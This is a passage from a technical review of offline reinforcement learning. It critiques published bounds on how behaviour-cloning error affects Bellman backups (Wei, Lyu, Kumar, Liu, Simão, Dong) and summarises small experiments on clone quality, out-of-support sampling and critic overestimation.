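The direction of the inequality is a separate problem. A supremum over datasets is at least as large as the value for any one dataset, so "δ is at least the right-hand side of the recursion" is true. But Wei and colleagues then replace g on the smaller side by the larger quantity |A|η, which can make the inequality false (5 is at least 4, but not at least 6). Even if the inequality held, it would give only a lower bound, and their advice that a better clone prevents an increase in the value error requires an upper bound.

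The factor |A| comes from adding up the clone's errors g as if they all had the same sign, but the errors sum to zero in every state because the clone's probabilities and the behaviour policy's both sum to 1. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 actions, and the clone gives one of them an extra 0.01, taken evenly from the rest. Then η = 0.01 and |A|η = 10. The second line of the recursion averages the next state's errors with weights that sum to 1, but after the substitution the weights sum to 11. At γ = 0.99, each step back would multiply an error by almost 11, when the correct factor is at most 0.99.

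The error in the target depends on how far the misplaced probability changes the average Q-value, which is at most ε · span(Q), as calculated earlier. In this example ε is 0.01. The number of actions is relevant only when nothing but the error per action is known. If no probability is off by more than η, then ε is at most |A|η/2. This bound is 5 in the example, although a total variation distance can never exceed 1, and it is infinite for continuous actions. Wei and colleagues call |A| the dimension of the action space, but their sum runs over individual actions, so the derivation needs |A| to be the number of actions. The mathematics therefore doesn't support their remark that cloning errors matter less when there are few actions.

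### The H² step

Wei and colleagues use one symbol for both the average rate of wrong actions in the lemma, m, and the error in one probability in the recursion, g. The lemma takes m as an input and bounds the loss from executing the policy by H²m. Wei and colleagues instead write that the generative error itself scales as H², which is impossible because an error in a probability never exceeds 1.

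The lemma also describes a situation that doesn't arise in a Bellman backup. Its H² comes from a policy that makes a mistake, drifts into unfamiliar states and makes more mistakes there. A backup takes an action from the clone at a next state s′ in the dataset but never executes it, and the following update starts again from a recorded state. The clone is therefore like the sequence predictor that always receives the correct previous output.

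Wei and colleagues cite a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for the proof of the lemma. Levine and colleagues present the lemma as a warning about distribution shift and call the example "somewhat orthogonal" to the tutorial's subject. They later explain that a shift in the states affects the deployed policy but not training, because these algorithms never evaluate the Q-function at a state outside the data. A shift in the actions does affect training.

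The lemma can be connected to Q-values when the backup uses one draw and the critic is accurate. The backup then estimates the return from executing the clone, and the lemma limits how far this return can fall below the behaviour policy's value at the start of an episode. The earlier bound on the gap between the two Q-functions has the same quadratic form, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. But this gap is not the e of the recursion. Inserting an H² into the recursion would also count the horizon twice, because the recursion already accumulates errors over the remaining steps.

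### Horizon dependence under log loss

Even for a clone that someone does execute, H² is often too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the maximum-likelihood fit that Wei and colleagues also assume. The data are n trajectories from a deterministic expert, the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, and the clone comes from a finite set Π of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ (here a small failure probability), executing the clone earns less than the expert by at most

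8R · log( 2|Π|/δ ) / n.

The horizon H does not appear explicitly in the new bound. The standard analysis, for a clone that minimises the number of wrong actions, has an extra factor of H. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H, so the new bound is linear in the horizon and the old one is quadratic. For example, if H = 1,000 and the logarithm divided by n is 0.001, the new bound limits the loss to 8 out of a possible 1,000, while the old bound is on the order of 1,000 and so rules nothing out.

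The improvement comes from analysing whole trajectories. Fitting by log loss amounts to estimating the probability of each complete trajectory, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on n and |Π| but not directly on H. Foster and colleagues then consider the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. For a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whichever of the two chooses the actions, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. The H²m lemma is still true and cannot be improved for a given m, but log loss controls the chance of any disagreement in an episode, which is a more useful quantity than m.

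The result has conditions, and offline datasets often violate them.

- Π must contain the expert. If it doesn't, and one measures the misfit by the rate of wrong actions, the factor of H returns and is unavoidable in general. A guarantee without H is possible under a stricter measure of misfit. D4RL's human demonstrations and maze data may break this condition.
- The clone must share its parameters across time steps, as a single network does. With a separate policy for every step, log |Π| grows with H, and the bound for dense rewards is quadratic again.
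- The fast rate needs a deterministic expert. For a stochastic one, the worst-case loss shrinks only as R · √(log|Π| / n). With R = H, the number of trajectories needed grows as H², and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general. The requirement becomes linear if no single action changes the expert's expected return by much.

Behaviour policies are frequently stochastic. Logs that mix several policies are a further difficulty, since no single memoryless policy need reproduce their trajectories.

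Foster and colleagues also varied the horizon in experiments, scaling rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the imitator's loss relative to the expert stayed flat as episodes became longer. On the Atari game BeamRider, it fell slightly. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, it rose with the horizon, but longer strings also required a more complex expert network.

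Continuous actions are harder for the theory to handle because a clone almost never reproduces one exactly, so it disagrees with a deterministic expert at practically every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither log loss nor counting wrong actions works when both the expert and the environment are deterministic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple cloning algorithms can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that longer demonstrations don't help. This worst case doesn't always occur, since Walker2d also has continuous actions and showed no such growth.

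The difficulty of imitation also depends on its target. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how much data a learner needs to match an expert's noise-free policy when the expert's recorded actions are noisy. Once the noise rate exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the horizon, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with H. Cloning in offline reinforcement learning is easier because the clone should copy the behaviour policy with its mistakes, and the Q-function has to tell the good actions from the bad.

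All these results concern executing the clone, so they apply to the Bellman backup only when it draws one action and the critic is accurate. In that case the bound of Foster and colleagues is useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, R is 100 for any episode length. If the behaviour policy is deterministic and meets their conditions, the clone's average value at the start of an episode is at most 800 · log(2|Π|/δ)/n below the behaviour policy's. This bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), not its square. It doesn't cover a critic that extrapolates to unsupported actions, or the exact Q-values that a max-over-N backup computes.

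### When the recursion makes cloning error matter

Wei and colleagues asked a good question, and their recursion partly answers it. In the recursion, the clone determines how much weight the dataset's errors receive but adds no error of its own.

Suppose the data contain an action that was tried only a few times in some state, with unusually good results, so its learned value is 20 too high. The behaviour policy takes this action once in 2,000 visits, so averaging over its probabilities adds an error of 0.01 to the value of the state. A clone that gives the action a probability of 5% adds an error of 1, and the second line of the recursion carries that back to earlier states. The out-of-support mass ℓ could still be zero, because the action is inside the support. If the clone instead shifted the same 5% between two actions that appear thousands of times in the dataset, e would hardly change,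 though the clone would have the same ε.

The advice to reduce cloning error therefore rests on a hypothesis about where the clone misplaces probability. According to the recursion, a better clone should help when it takes probability away from actions that are missing from the data or rare in it, but a lower ε alone should help little. The recursion gives no reason to expect the benefit to grow with the number of actions or with H². Wei and colleagues tested the advice by adding a second network to correct the clone's output. Because the theorem does not establish that the advice works, the evidence has to come from the scores in such experiments.

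## Other published bounds that include a cloning error

A backup that samples from a clone can miss the good actions because it draws too few samples, or it can draw an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Published theorems mostly treat these failures separately, and several omit the clone's error even though the algorithm depends on a clone. A line or two of algebra is usually enough to add it.

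### Drawing too few actions

Ghasemipour and colleagues show that, for tabular Q-functions, one max-over-N backup reduces the largest gap between any two Q-functions to at most γ times its previous size, whatever N is. If both functions use the same N sampled actions and Q₁ rates the action â highest, the first maximum is Q₁(â) and the second is at least Q₂(â). The first maximum therefore exceeds the second by at most the largest gap between the functions. The same holds with the functions swapped, and discounting multiplies this bound by γ.

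So the tabular backup converges even with a bad clone and a huge N. Sampling and taking the maximum can't by themselves cause the divergence in the one-state loop.

The function that the backup converges to, Q_N, never falls as N grows. It approaches Q*, which here means the Q-function of the best policy inside the support of whatever policy supplies the samples. Define

Δ(s, N) = max over supported a of Q*(s, a) − E[ max{ Q*(s, a₁), …, Q*(s, a_N) } ].

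This is the average loss in state s from taking the best of N samples instead of the best supported action. The bound is then

largest gap between Q_N and Q* ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · max over s of Δ(s, N).

The proof starts from Q* and applies the max-over-N backup repeatedly. The first backup lowers the values by at most γ times the largest Δ, and each later backup changes them by at most γ times the previous change. Summing these bounds gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

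If the best actions have probability at least p in every state, all N draws miss them with probability at most (1 − p)^N, so Δ is at most (1 − p)^N times the range of possible values. For p = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 100, the bound is about 3,450 with ten draws, which is useless, and 51 with 50 draws. It takes 88 draws to bring it below 1.

The bound is tighter than those numbers suggest. If the sampling policy in the example of staying and leaving stays only one time in ten, fifty draws miss "stay" 0.5% of the time, and the value of staying comes out at 66 instead of 100. The loss is 34, and the bound is 51.

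Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest plotting Δ against N to measure how hard an offline problem is. Q* is unknown in practice, but the bound also holds with Q_N in place of Q* inside Δ. For N = 1, this version bounds the difference between Q* and the behaviour policy's Q-function by γ/(1 − γ) times that policy's largest advantage, where the advantage is how far an action's value exceeds the policy's average in that state.

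None of this includes a cloning error. The theorem holds for any policy that supplies the samples. If that policy is a clone, Q* is the value function of the best policy within the clone's support. That best policy may rely on actions that are absent from the data, but the theorem assumes their values are exact, so it includes no penalty for leaving the true behaviour policy's support.

The clone's error does affect the chance of missing good actions. A clone within total variation distance ε of the behaviour policy gives the good actions probability at least p − ε, so the worst case for Δ becomes (1 − p + ε)^N times the range. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, fifty draws miss the good actions up to 7.7% of the time, about 15 times as often as with an exact clone. If ε is at least p, the clone may never draw them.

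### Leaving the support

Of the five propositions in the paper on Mildly Conservative Q-Learning (MCQ), only the last measures the clone's error. Lyu and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between clone and behaviour policy is at most ε in every state, with ε below one half. They conclude that

E[ max of Q over N clone samples ] ≤ max over supported a of Q(s, a) + (1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) · r_max/(1 − γ),

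where r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The proof puts the clone's out-of-support mass at 2ε or less. All N draws are then supported with probability at least (1 − 2ε)^N, and in that case the sampled maximum can't beat the best supported value. Otherwise the proof allows the sampled maximum to be as high as r_max/(1 − γ), the largest return that any policy could earn.

Lyu and colleagues title the proposition "No erroneous overestimation will occur", but the inequality is weaker than that. With N = 10, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, its last term is about 18 for ε = 0.01 and 65 for ε = 0.05, while Q-values can be at most 100.

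Part of that is slack, because the out-of-support mass can't exceed ε. Replacing 2ε with ε lowers the two numbers to about 10 and 40 and makes the condition ε < ½ unnecessary.

The upper bound can also be too low. The last step of the proof is valid only if the best supported value is not negative, but the paper allows negative rewards. For example, if every supported action is worth −100, the critic assigns 100 to an unsupported one, and the clone gives that action a probability of 5%, the sampled maximum over ten draws averages about −20, while the proposition's upper bound is −35. The proposition is correct when rewards are never negative.

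Two limits matter more than these details. The proposition covers a single sampled maximum, computed from a given critic, and does not follow the error through repeated backups. Take the one-state loop again, but let every action pay 0.5, so that the true value is 50. The critic rates unsupported actions at 100, the highest legal value, and ℓ = 0.01. With ten draws, the sampled maximum initially exceeds the true value by 4.8, well within the 18 that the proposition allows. Repeated max-over-10 backups then settle at

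x = (0.5 + γ · p · 100) / (1 − γ(1 − p)) ≈ 95, with p = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096.

An excess of 4.8 in one target has become an excess of 45 in the Q-function.

The other limitation is that the proposition assumes the cap holds, but a neural critic can exceed it. This assumption excludes the case that would worry a practitioner most.

This bound is too pessimistic about MCQ, which uses the sampled maximum only as the substitute target for the actor's actions. Suppose the critic values an unsupported action 5 higher than the best supported one, and the clone samples it in 9.6% of sets of ten draws. The substitute target is then only 0.48 too high on average. If the actor also proposes that action, training reduces its excess from 5 to 0.48, and the next round reduces it to about 0.05, a correction that a max-over-N backup lacks.

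### Choosing N

Increasing N has opposite effects on the two failures. Suppose good actions have probability 0.1 under the clone, and the clone puts 1% of its probability outside the support.

| Draws N | All draws miss the good actions | At least one draw leaves the support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% |
| 25 | 7% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 63% |

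The best N depends on how much error each failure causes. Suppose a miss lowers the target by g and an escape from the support raises it by U. If g = U, the sum of the sizes of the two errors is smallest at about 25 draws. If U = 10g, a single draw is best. When g = U, a clone with a tenth of the out-of-support mass (ℓ = 0.001) raises the best N to only about 45, but reduces the combined error by more than a factor of five.

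This rule covers only one target, and it probably favours a large N too much. Of the two errors, only escapes can make the Q-function diverge. The errors also have opposite signs, so an N tuned until the average Q-value looks right may just be balancing one against the other.

### Thresholds instead of samples

Kumar and colleagues study a backup that doesn't sample. It takes the maximum over a fixed set Π of policies, and the question is how large to make the set. Their error recursion, given earlier, leads to a bound on how far the resulting values are from the optimum, averaged over starting states:

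γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ̄ + α(Π)/(1 − γ).

- δ̄ is the regression error of one backup. It averages over the states in the data and, in each state, takes the policy in Π that meets the largest expected error.
- C(Π), the concentrability coefficient, measures how much more often the policies in Π can visit a state than the data do. It equals 1 if Π contains only the policy that collected the data, and it can be infinite if some policy in Π reaches states that the data lack.
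- α(Π) is the most that one backup of the optimal Q-function loses because the maximum runs over Π and not over all actions.

The first term in the proof has an extra factor of 2 that is missing from the theorem. Enlarging Π lowers α and raises C, which is the trade-off between reaching good actions and staying near the data.

Kumar and colleagues then choose Π by a threshold. A policy belongs to Π if it never takes an action whose probability under β is below τ. (They write ε for the threshold, which is not a cloning error.) For this set,

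C(Π) ≤ C(β) · ( 1 + γ(1 − τ) / ((1 − γ) · f(τ)) ),

where f(τ) is the smallest share of the data in any state that such a policy can reach. With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.1 and a state that makes up a thousandth of the data, the factor in brackets is about 89,000. Multiplying by γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900, leaves nothing one could use as a number. The formula is informative only about direction: a stricter threshold lowers C and raises α.

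Both theorems assume β is known, but a clone β̂ can easily replace it when actions are discrete. If β̂(a|s) is within ε of β(a|s) and ε < τ, then every action with β̂(a|s) ≥ τ has β(a|s) ≥ τ − ε > 0, so it is in the support of β. The theorem then applies with τ − ε in place of τ. Every action with β(a|s) ≥ τ + ε passes the threshold, so good actions are kept if they are common enough.

Thresholding has an advantage over sampling. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, no unsupported action can pass the threshold, however many actions the backup compares, while fifty samples from the same clone may include an unsupported action 39% of the time. The argument fails for continuous actions, because a small total variation distance doesn't limit the error of a density at one point. A clone can put a narrow, tall spike on an unsupported action while barely increasing ε, and a density threshold like the one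 in Flow Actor-Critic would let that action through. The argument also doesn't apply to BEAR, the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues built on this theory, because BEAR does not use a threshold.

### An explicit term for the density error

A threshold on β(a|s) has another weakness, unrelated to the accuracy of the clone. If a state occurs once in the data, a clone that counts actions gives the recorded action a probability of 1, so the action passes any threshold even though its value is estimated from a single sample. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) make this objection to BCQ and BEAR in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, and apply the threshold to the joint density of state and action instead.

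Let μ(s, a) be the density of the data and μ̂(s, a) an estimate of it. Their backup keeps the value of a next pair (s′, a′) if μ̂(s′, a′) ≥ b and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Zero is the most pessimistic choice because they assume that all Q-values lie between 0 and V_max. They assume further that

- the total variation distance between μ̂ and μ is at most ε_μ, with high probability;
- no policy reaches any state-action pair at any step with a density above U (for discrete states and actions, U is at most 1);
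- the class of Q-functions can represent the result of a backup, up to a small error.

They compare the learned policy with the best policy that rarely visits pairs below the threshold. The shortfall in return is a sum of several terms, including the regression error, which shrinks as 1/√n with n transitions, and the comparison policy's chance of leaving the covered region. The density error contributes

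2 · (U/b) · V_max · ε_μ / (1 − γ)²

for a version that takes the maximum over actions in each backup, and

6 · (U/b) · V_max · ε_μ / (1 − γ)³

for a version that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. (The maximising version carries an additional term, which is small only if the comparison policy is already close to the best choice among covered pairs.)

This bound includes a cloning error with a coefficient. If the state frequencies were exact, ε_μ would be the average of ε over the states in the data. Bounding this average is a weaker requirement than that of Lyu and colleagues, which must hold even in the worst state, where the clone has the least data. The term is linear in ε_μ and doesn't contain N, because the backup never samples from the density model.

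But with γ = 0.99, V_max = 100, U = 1 and b = 0.001, even the smaller of the two terms is two billion times ε_μ. Liu and colleagues note that maximum likelihood typically gives errors of order 1/√n, so a million transitions might bring ε_μ down to about 0.001. The bound would then be two million, when values are at most 100. Lowering b to cover more of the data loosens the bound further, because a small density error then matters more relative to the threshold.

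The idea of filtering rare states has better support than the constants. In two small decision problems, Liu and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times per sample size. Algorithms that use only action probabilities found the best policy less often as the data grew, because rare events began to appear and the algorithms relied on them. The problem disappeared with very large samples. The joint filter succeeded in both problems. On Hopper, with 100,000 transitions from a noisy, near-optimal policy, BCQ first did better than its own clone and then lost that advantage. Filtering out the 2% of states with the lowest estimated density, with no other changes, prevented the loss. This is only one task with five runs, but it suggests that some of the damage attributed to the clone comes from rare states.

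### Replacing ε with the amount of data

Total variation distance is hard to measure when β is unknown. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, avoid it by bounding the cloning error through the size of the dataset. Their goal is modest. With high probability, the new policy should earn at most ζ less than the behaviour policy. The algorithm they start from, SPIBB, copies the behaviour policy's probabilities for every state-action pair that occurs too rarely in the data and optimises the rest. It needs β as an input, so they replace β with a clone that counts:

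β̂(a|s) = (times a occurs in s) / (visits to s), and uniform in states without visits.

Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, n the number of trajectories and R_max the largest absolute reward. If the original algorithm guarantees a shortfall of at most ζ with probability 1 − δ, the version with a clone guarantees at most

ζ + 2R_max/(1 − γ) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

with probability 1 − δ − 2δ′, where δ′ is a failure probability that one chooses.

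The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. The first compares the new policy with the clone, and the original guarantee covers it if one treats the clone as the policy that produced the data. The second compares the clone with β, and is at most R_max times the difference in how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. Simão and colleagues bound that difference by comparing each policy's visits with those in the dataset. The visits in the data are close to those of β by a standard concentration inequality, and close to those of the clone because the clone was fitted to them. Simão and colleagues justify this last step, and treating the clone as the source of the data, with informal arguments about correlation.

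For 50 states, 4 actions, 2,000 trajectories, γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the extra term is about 78, while values range from −100 to 100. Getting it below 1 takes about 12 million trajectories. No setting of the algorithm can reduce it. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a guaranteed improvement over that policy.

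The bound scales with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), rather than its square. As in the analysis by Foster and colleagues, the improvement comes from counting data in whole trajectories, and is partly a result of that choice of unit. For a fixed number of transitions, longer episodes mean fewer trajectories, so Simão and colleagues put the total dependence at roughly the 3/2 power of the horizon.

The bound fits only one of the two failures. A clone that counts never gives probability to an unseen action in a state that the data contain, so ℓ is zero there and the whole cloning error consists of wrong probabilities on supported actions. A neural clone offers no such protection. The theorem is also limited to finite problems and to the return of the final policy, so it doesn't bound the Q-function. (Their experiments, which go beyond finite problems, compare the clone with the true policy directly.)

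### A behaviour critic without a cloning term

A newer method uses the clone to build a reference for the critic. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a correction to the usual backup for a policy π:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ] + η · ( Q_β(s, a) − Q(s, a) ).

The correction pulls the critic down where it exceeds the behaviour policy's Q-function and up where it falls short. The main theorem bounds the distance between the resulting critic and the true Q-function of π. The bound has two terms, one proportional to the total variation distance between π and β and the other to the error in the estimated transition probabilities. It has no term for cloning error, although the method incurs one. The network that stands in for Q_β learns from targets that use actions sampled from a diffusion clone,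 so at best it learns Q_β̂.

A lemma in the same paper bounds the gap between the Q-functions of any two policies by 2γ · r_max · ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is their largest total variation distance. This is the bound γ · ε · span(Q)/(1 − γ) derived above, with span(Q) at its maximum for rewards between −r_max and r_max. Applied to the clone and β, the lemma bounds the error in the reference.

How much of that error reaches the critic depends on η. The published bound has 1 − γ − η in the denominator, so it is valid only if γ + η is below 1. Dong and colleagues set η to 0.35 in their experiments, which would require γ < 0.65, far below the usual values. Moving the term −η · Q to the left-hand side before taking absolute values gives a better result. If the reference is off by at most E, the fixed point of the backup shifts by at most

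η/(1 + η − γ) · E,

which works for any η. With η = 0.35 and γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.97, so practically the whole error of the reference can end up in the critic. The one mitigating feature is that the reference uses a single draw from the clone, which keeps the chance of an unsupported action at ℓ.

### Dependence on ε, N and γ

Each of these results assumes a tabular setting, an upper limit on Q or a fixed limit on the error of each backup, so none can be used to predict when a cloning error will make training diverge. The table shows how each bound scales when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest possible value is therefore 1/(1 − γ).

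| Result | Quantity it bounds | Cloning error | Draws N | Discount factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Gap between Q_N and the best Q-function in the clone's support | Absent; lowers p to p − ε at worst | Shrinks as (1 − p)^N | 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Lyu and colleagues | Excess of one sampled maximum over the best supported value | 1 − (1 − 2ε)^N, about 2Nε when small | Grows towards the ceiling on Q | 1/(1 − γ) |
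| Kumar and colleagues | Distance of the learned values from the optimum | Absent; lowers the threshold from τ to τ − ε | None | 1/(1 − γ)², or 1/(1 − γ)³ with the threshold bound on C |
| Liu and colleagues, maximising version | Return lost against the best covered policy | Linear in ε_μ, times U/b | None | 1/(1 − γ)³ |
| Liu and colleagues, alternating version | Return lost against the best covered policy | Linear in ε_μ, times U/b | None | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ |
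| Simão and colleagues | Return lost against the behaviour policy | Replaced by 1/√n for n trajectories | None | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Dong and colleagues | Distance of the corrected critic from the true Q-function of π | Absent; the lemma adds a term linear in ε | None | 1/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ − η)) |

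## Tests on small problems where the true behaviour policy is known

The published bounds depend on the size of the cloning error, which nobody can compute on a real dataset because a typical state has only one recorded action. Researchers get around this by choosing the behaviour policy themselves, in a problem small enough to inspect. Such tests can show what kind of error a type of model makes and whether that error helps or hurts, but not how much damage it would do with a neural critic and dozens of action dimensions.

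### Why squared distance misleads

A tempting substitute for the true error is to sample one action from the clone in each recorded state and average its squared distance to the recorded action. Because the two actions are independent draws, for a one-dimensional action this average equals

Var(β̂) + Var(β) + (mean of β̂ − mean of β)².

The score depends only on the clone's mean and variance, so two clones that match on both get the same score even if they distribute probability differently over actions. The lowest possible score goes to a clone that always outputs the behaviour policy's average action.

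Suppose the behaviour policy chooses −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, like drivers who pass an obstacle on either side.

| Clone | Average squared distance | Cloning error ε | Out-of-support mass ℓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ⅛, ¾ and ⅛ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The clone that always hits the obstacle scores best. An exact copy of the behaviour policy ties with a clone that reproduces only half of the behaviour and with one that never takes a recorded action. Scoring only the clone sample nearest to each recorded action doesn't fix this, because a clone that scatters its samples everywhere would then score very well.

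A better measure is the average log-probability that the clone gives to recorded actions held back from training. This average equals minus the entropy of β, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from β to β̂, which is zero only for an exact copy. The entropy is unknown but the same for every clone, so the measure ranks clones by that divergence. The clone must have a density that can be computed, as a Gaussian, an autoregressive model or a flow model does.

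Even this measure barely reflects the error that matters most in a max-over-N backup. A clone that moves 1% of its probability outside the support, and is otherwise exact, loses 0.01 in average log-probability. A clone that assigns probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 to two actions that are equally likely under the true policy loses the same amount. With 50 draws, the second clone almost always finds both actions and never leaves the support, while the first has a 39% chance of sampling at least one unsupported action.

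### Five clones of a four-mode policy

Chae and colleagues tested five clones of a behaviour policy with a known formula. The problem has a single state, and actions are points in a plane. The policy picks one of four modes, at (±0.5, ±0.5), with equal probability, and adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.008 (a standard deviation of 0.09) in each dimension. Neighbouring modes are 11 standard deviations apart, so almost no actions fall between them. Every network has four hidden layers of 512 units. The sample count is not given in the dataset description.

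For the CVAE and the diffusion models, Chae and colleagues plot a lower bound on the log-density instead of the density itself.

| Clone | Where its samples fall | Density estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Around the empty centre | Highest in the empty centre |
| CVAE | In all four modes, with a noticeable number outside | Bound far from the true density |
| Diffusion, 10 steps | Less reliably in the modes than with 50 steps | Bound barely separates the modes |
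| Diffusion, 50 steps | Mostly in the modes | Bound barely separates the modes |
| Flow, 10 steps | In the modes | Close to the true density |

The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean at the centre and a standard deviation of 0.51 in each dimension, so its density is 2.6 times as high at the centre as in the middle of a mode. Circles around the modes with a radius of 0.27, three times each mode's standard deviation, contain 99% of the behaviour policy's actions but only about 21% of the Gaussian's samples. The critic would have to evaluate the rest without data nearby.

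The diffusion model with 50 steps samples well but estimates density poorly. It would therefore be a good clone for use (a), where the Bellman backup needs only candidate actions, but a poor one for the critic penalty in Flow Actor-Critic, a case of use (c) that compares an action's density with a threshold. Other methods in use (c), such as Mildly Conservative Q-Learning, need only samples. The weak density estimate may come from the bound rather than the model. A diffusion model has a deterministic sampler that follows a velocity field, much as a flow does, so in principle the formula for a flow's density also applies to it.

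How well a flow clone works also depends on the number of integration steps used to sample it, which can be changed without retraining. Chae and colleagues varied this number and found that the samples were clearly worse below 10 steps. With 3 steps, the density no longer separated the modes from the space between them. With 10 to 50 steps, both the samples and the density were good.

This evidence consists of plots compared by eye, with no value for ε or ℓ. The plots are enough to reject the Gaussian but not to choose between good clones. In a plot of 1,000 samples, an out-of-support mass of 0.01 gives about ten stray points, and a mass of 0.001 gives about one. The two plots would look much alike, but the clone with the larger mass is far more dangerous in a backup with many draws.

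Small errors also add up over action dimensions. If each dimension of a cloned policy's action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside the behaviour policy's support, the whole action falls outside it 2% of the time in this two-dimensional problem, but 21% of the time with the 24 joints of D4RL's simulated hand.

A test with one state also leaves out the hardest part of cloning, which is inferring a distribution from similar states. In *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023) use a test with many states, where actions come from state-dependent mixtures of two Gaussians and some states are missing from the training data. They leave out Q-learning to isolate the cloning. They describe Diffusion-QL, which uses a diffusion model as its actor, as often unstable in states outside the data. This instability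 matters more for a clone that acts in the environment than for one used in a Bellman backup, because the backup mostly samples actions at states the clone has trained on.

### What a wrong density does to a critic

Chae and colleagues also built a problem in which the true Q-function is known. There is one state, the action is a number between −1 and 1, and the episode ends after one action. The true value has a high peak of about 26 at −0.5 and a lower one of about 10 at 0.5. Most of the data (80%) lie around 0.5, and the rest around −0.3, where the value is about 18.

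One of the methods they ran is Supported Value Regularization (SVR), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023. It adds two terms to the critic's loss. One pulls the Q-values of sampled actions down towards the lowest possible value. The other cancels that pull on recorded actions by giving each a weight of ζ/β̂, where ζ is the density from which SVR samples. The net strength of the pull on an action is then proportional to

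ζ · ( 1 − β/β̂ ).

If the clone of the behaviour policy is exact, the penalty is zero on every supported action. If the clone gives a recorded action only a third of its true density, the penalty becomes −2ζ and raises the value instead of holding it down.

With a Gaussian clone, SVR's critic overestimated actions outside the data, and its actor chose them. Chae and colleagues limited the penalty to between −10,000 and 10,000, as SVR's published code does, and still saw ratios near that limit. They didn't run SVR with the flow clone, so it's unclear how much of the error came from the Gaussian. Because the episode has one step, all of this error arises before any Bellman backup can propagate it.

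### The cost of estimating the behaviour policy

Simão and colleagues run SPIBB and a variant, Soft-SPIBB, with both the true behaviour policy and a clone of it. Only the source of the behaviour probabilities changes, so any difference in the results comes from cloning. SPIBB copies the behaviour probabilities for rare state-action pairs, while Soft-SPIBB limits how far the new policy may move from the behaviour policy in each state, and movement on poorly covered actions uses up more of that limit.

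In the finite version, each problem is a random environment with 50 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The behaviour policy's performance is 90% of the way from random to optimal, and the cloned policy is estimated from action counts. The datasets contain between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, and each setting is run with 250,000 random seeds.

When run by itself, the clone did slightly worse on average than the true policy on small datasets, but it soon caught up as the datasets grew. With few trajectories, its worst 1% of runs were much worse than the true policy's. Yet both algorithms did slightly better on average with the clone than with the true policy. For a problem of this size, the theorem from the same paper allowed an extra loss of up to 78 at γ = 0.99 with 2,000 trajectories.

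Simão and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors in the clone, which gives the best action too much probability in some states and too little in others. The algorithm steers towards the first kind of state and away from the second, so the errors don't cancel. The same kind of selection makes a max-over-N backup overestimate Q-values, and the excess there doesn't correspond to any real reward. Here the selection does no harm, because a policy that copies a clone with too much probability on a good action takes that action more often and earns more.

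The gain disappeared in a larger problem, a simulated helicopter with a continuous position and velocity and nine possible thrusts. An episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast. Otherwise, it ends when the helicopter leaves the area, with a reward between −1 and 10 that depends on how close it is to a target corner. Simão and colleagues compared the true policy with two clones, a neural classifier and a pseudo-count, which counts the actions taken in nearby states. The table gives average returns over 1,000 datasets of each size.

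| Source of the probabilities | Transitions | Run by itself | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True policy | 3,000 | 2.27 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Neural clone | 3,000 | 1.47 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Pseudo-count clone | 3,000 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| True policy | 10,000 | 2.27 | 3.34 | 3.54 |
| Neural clone | 10,000 | 1.88 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pseudo-count clone | 10,000 | 1.26 | 2.75 | 3.45 |

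Estimating the behaviour policy lowered average performance by 0.3 to 0.6 with 3,000 transitions and by 0.1 to 0.6 with 10,000. It also made the algorithms less reliable. With 3,000 transitions, SPIBB beat the true policy's average in 93% of runs when it had the true probabilities, but in 58% when it had the neural clone. A constraint based on an inexact clone was still far better than no constraint. Double DQN, a standard unconstrained algorithm, averaged −0.77 on the smaller datasets and 0.25 on the larger.

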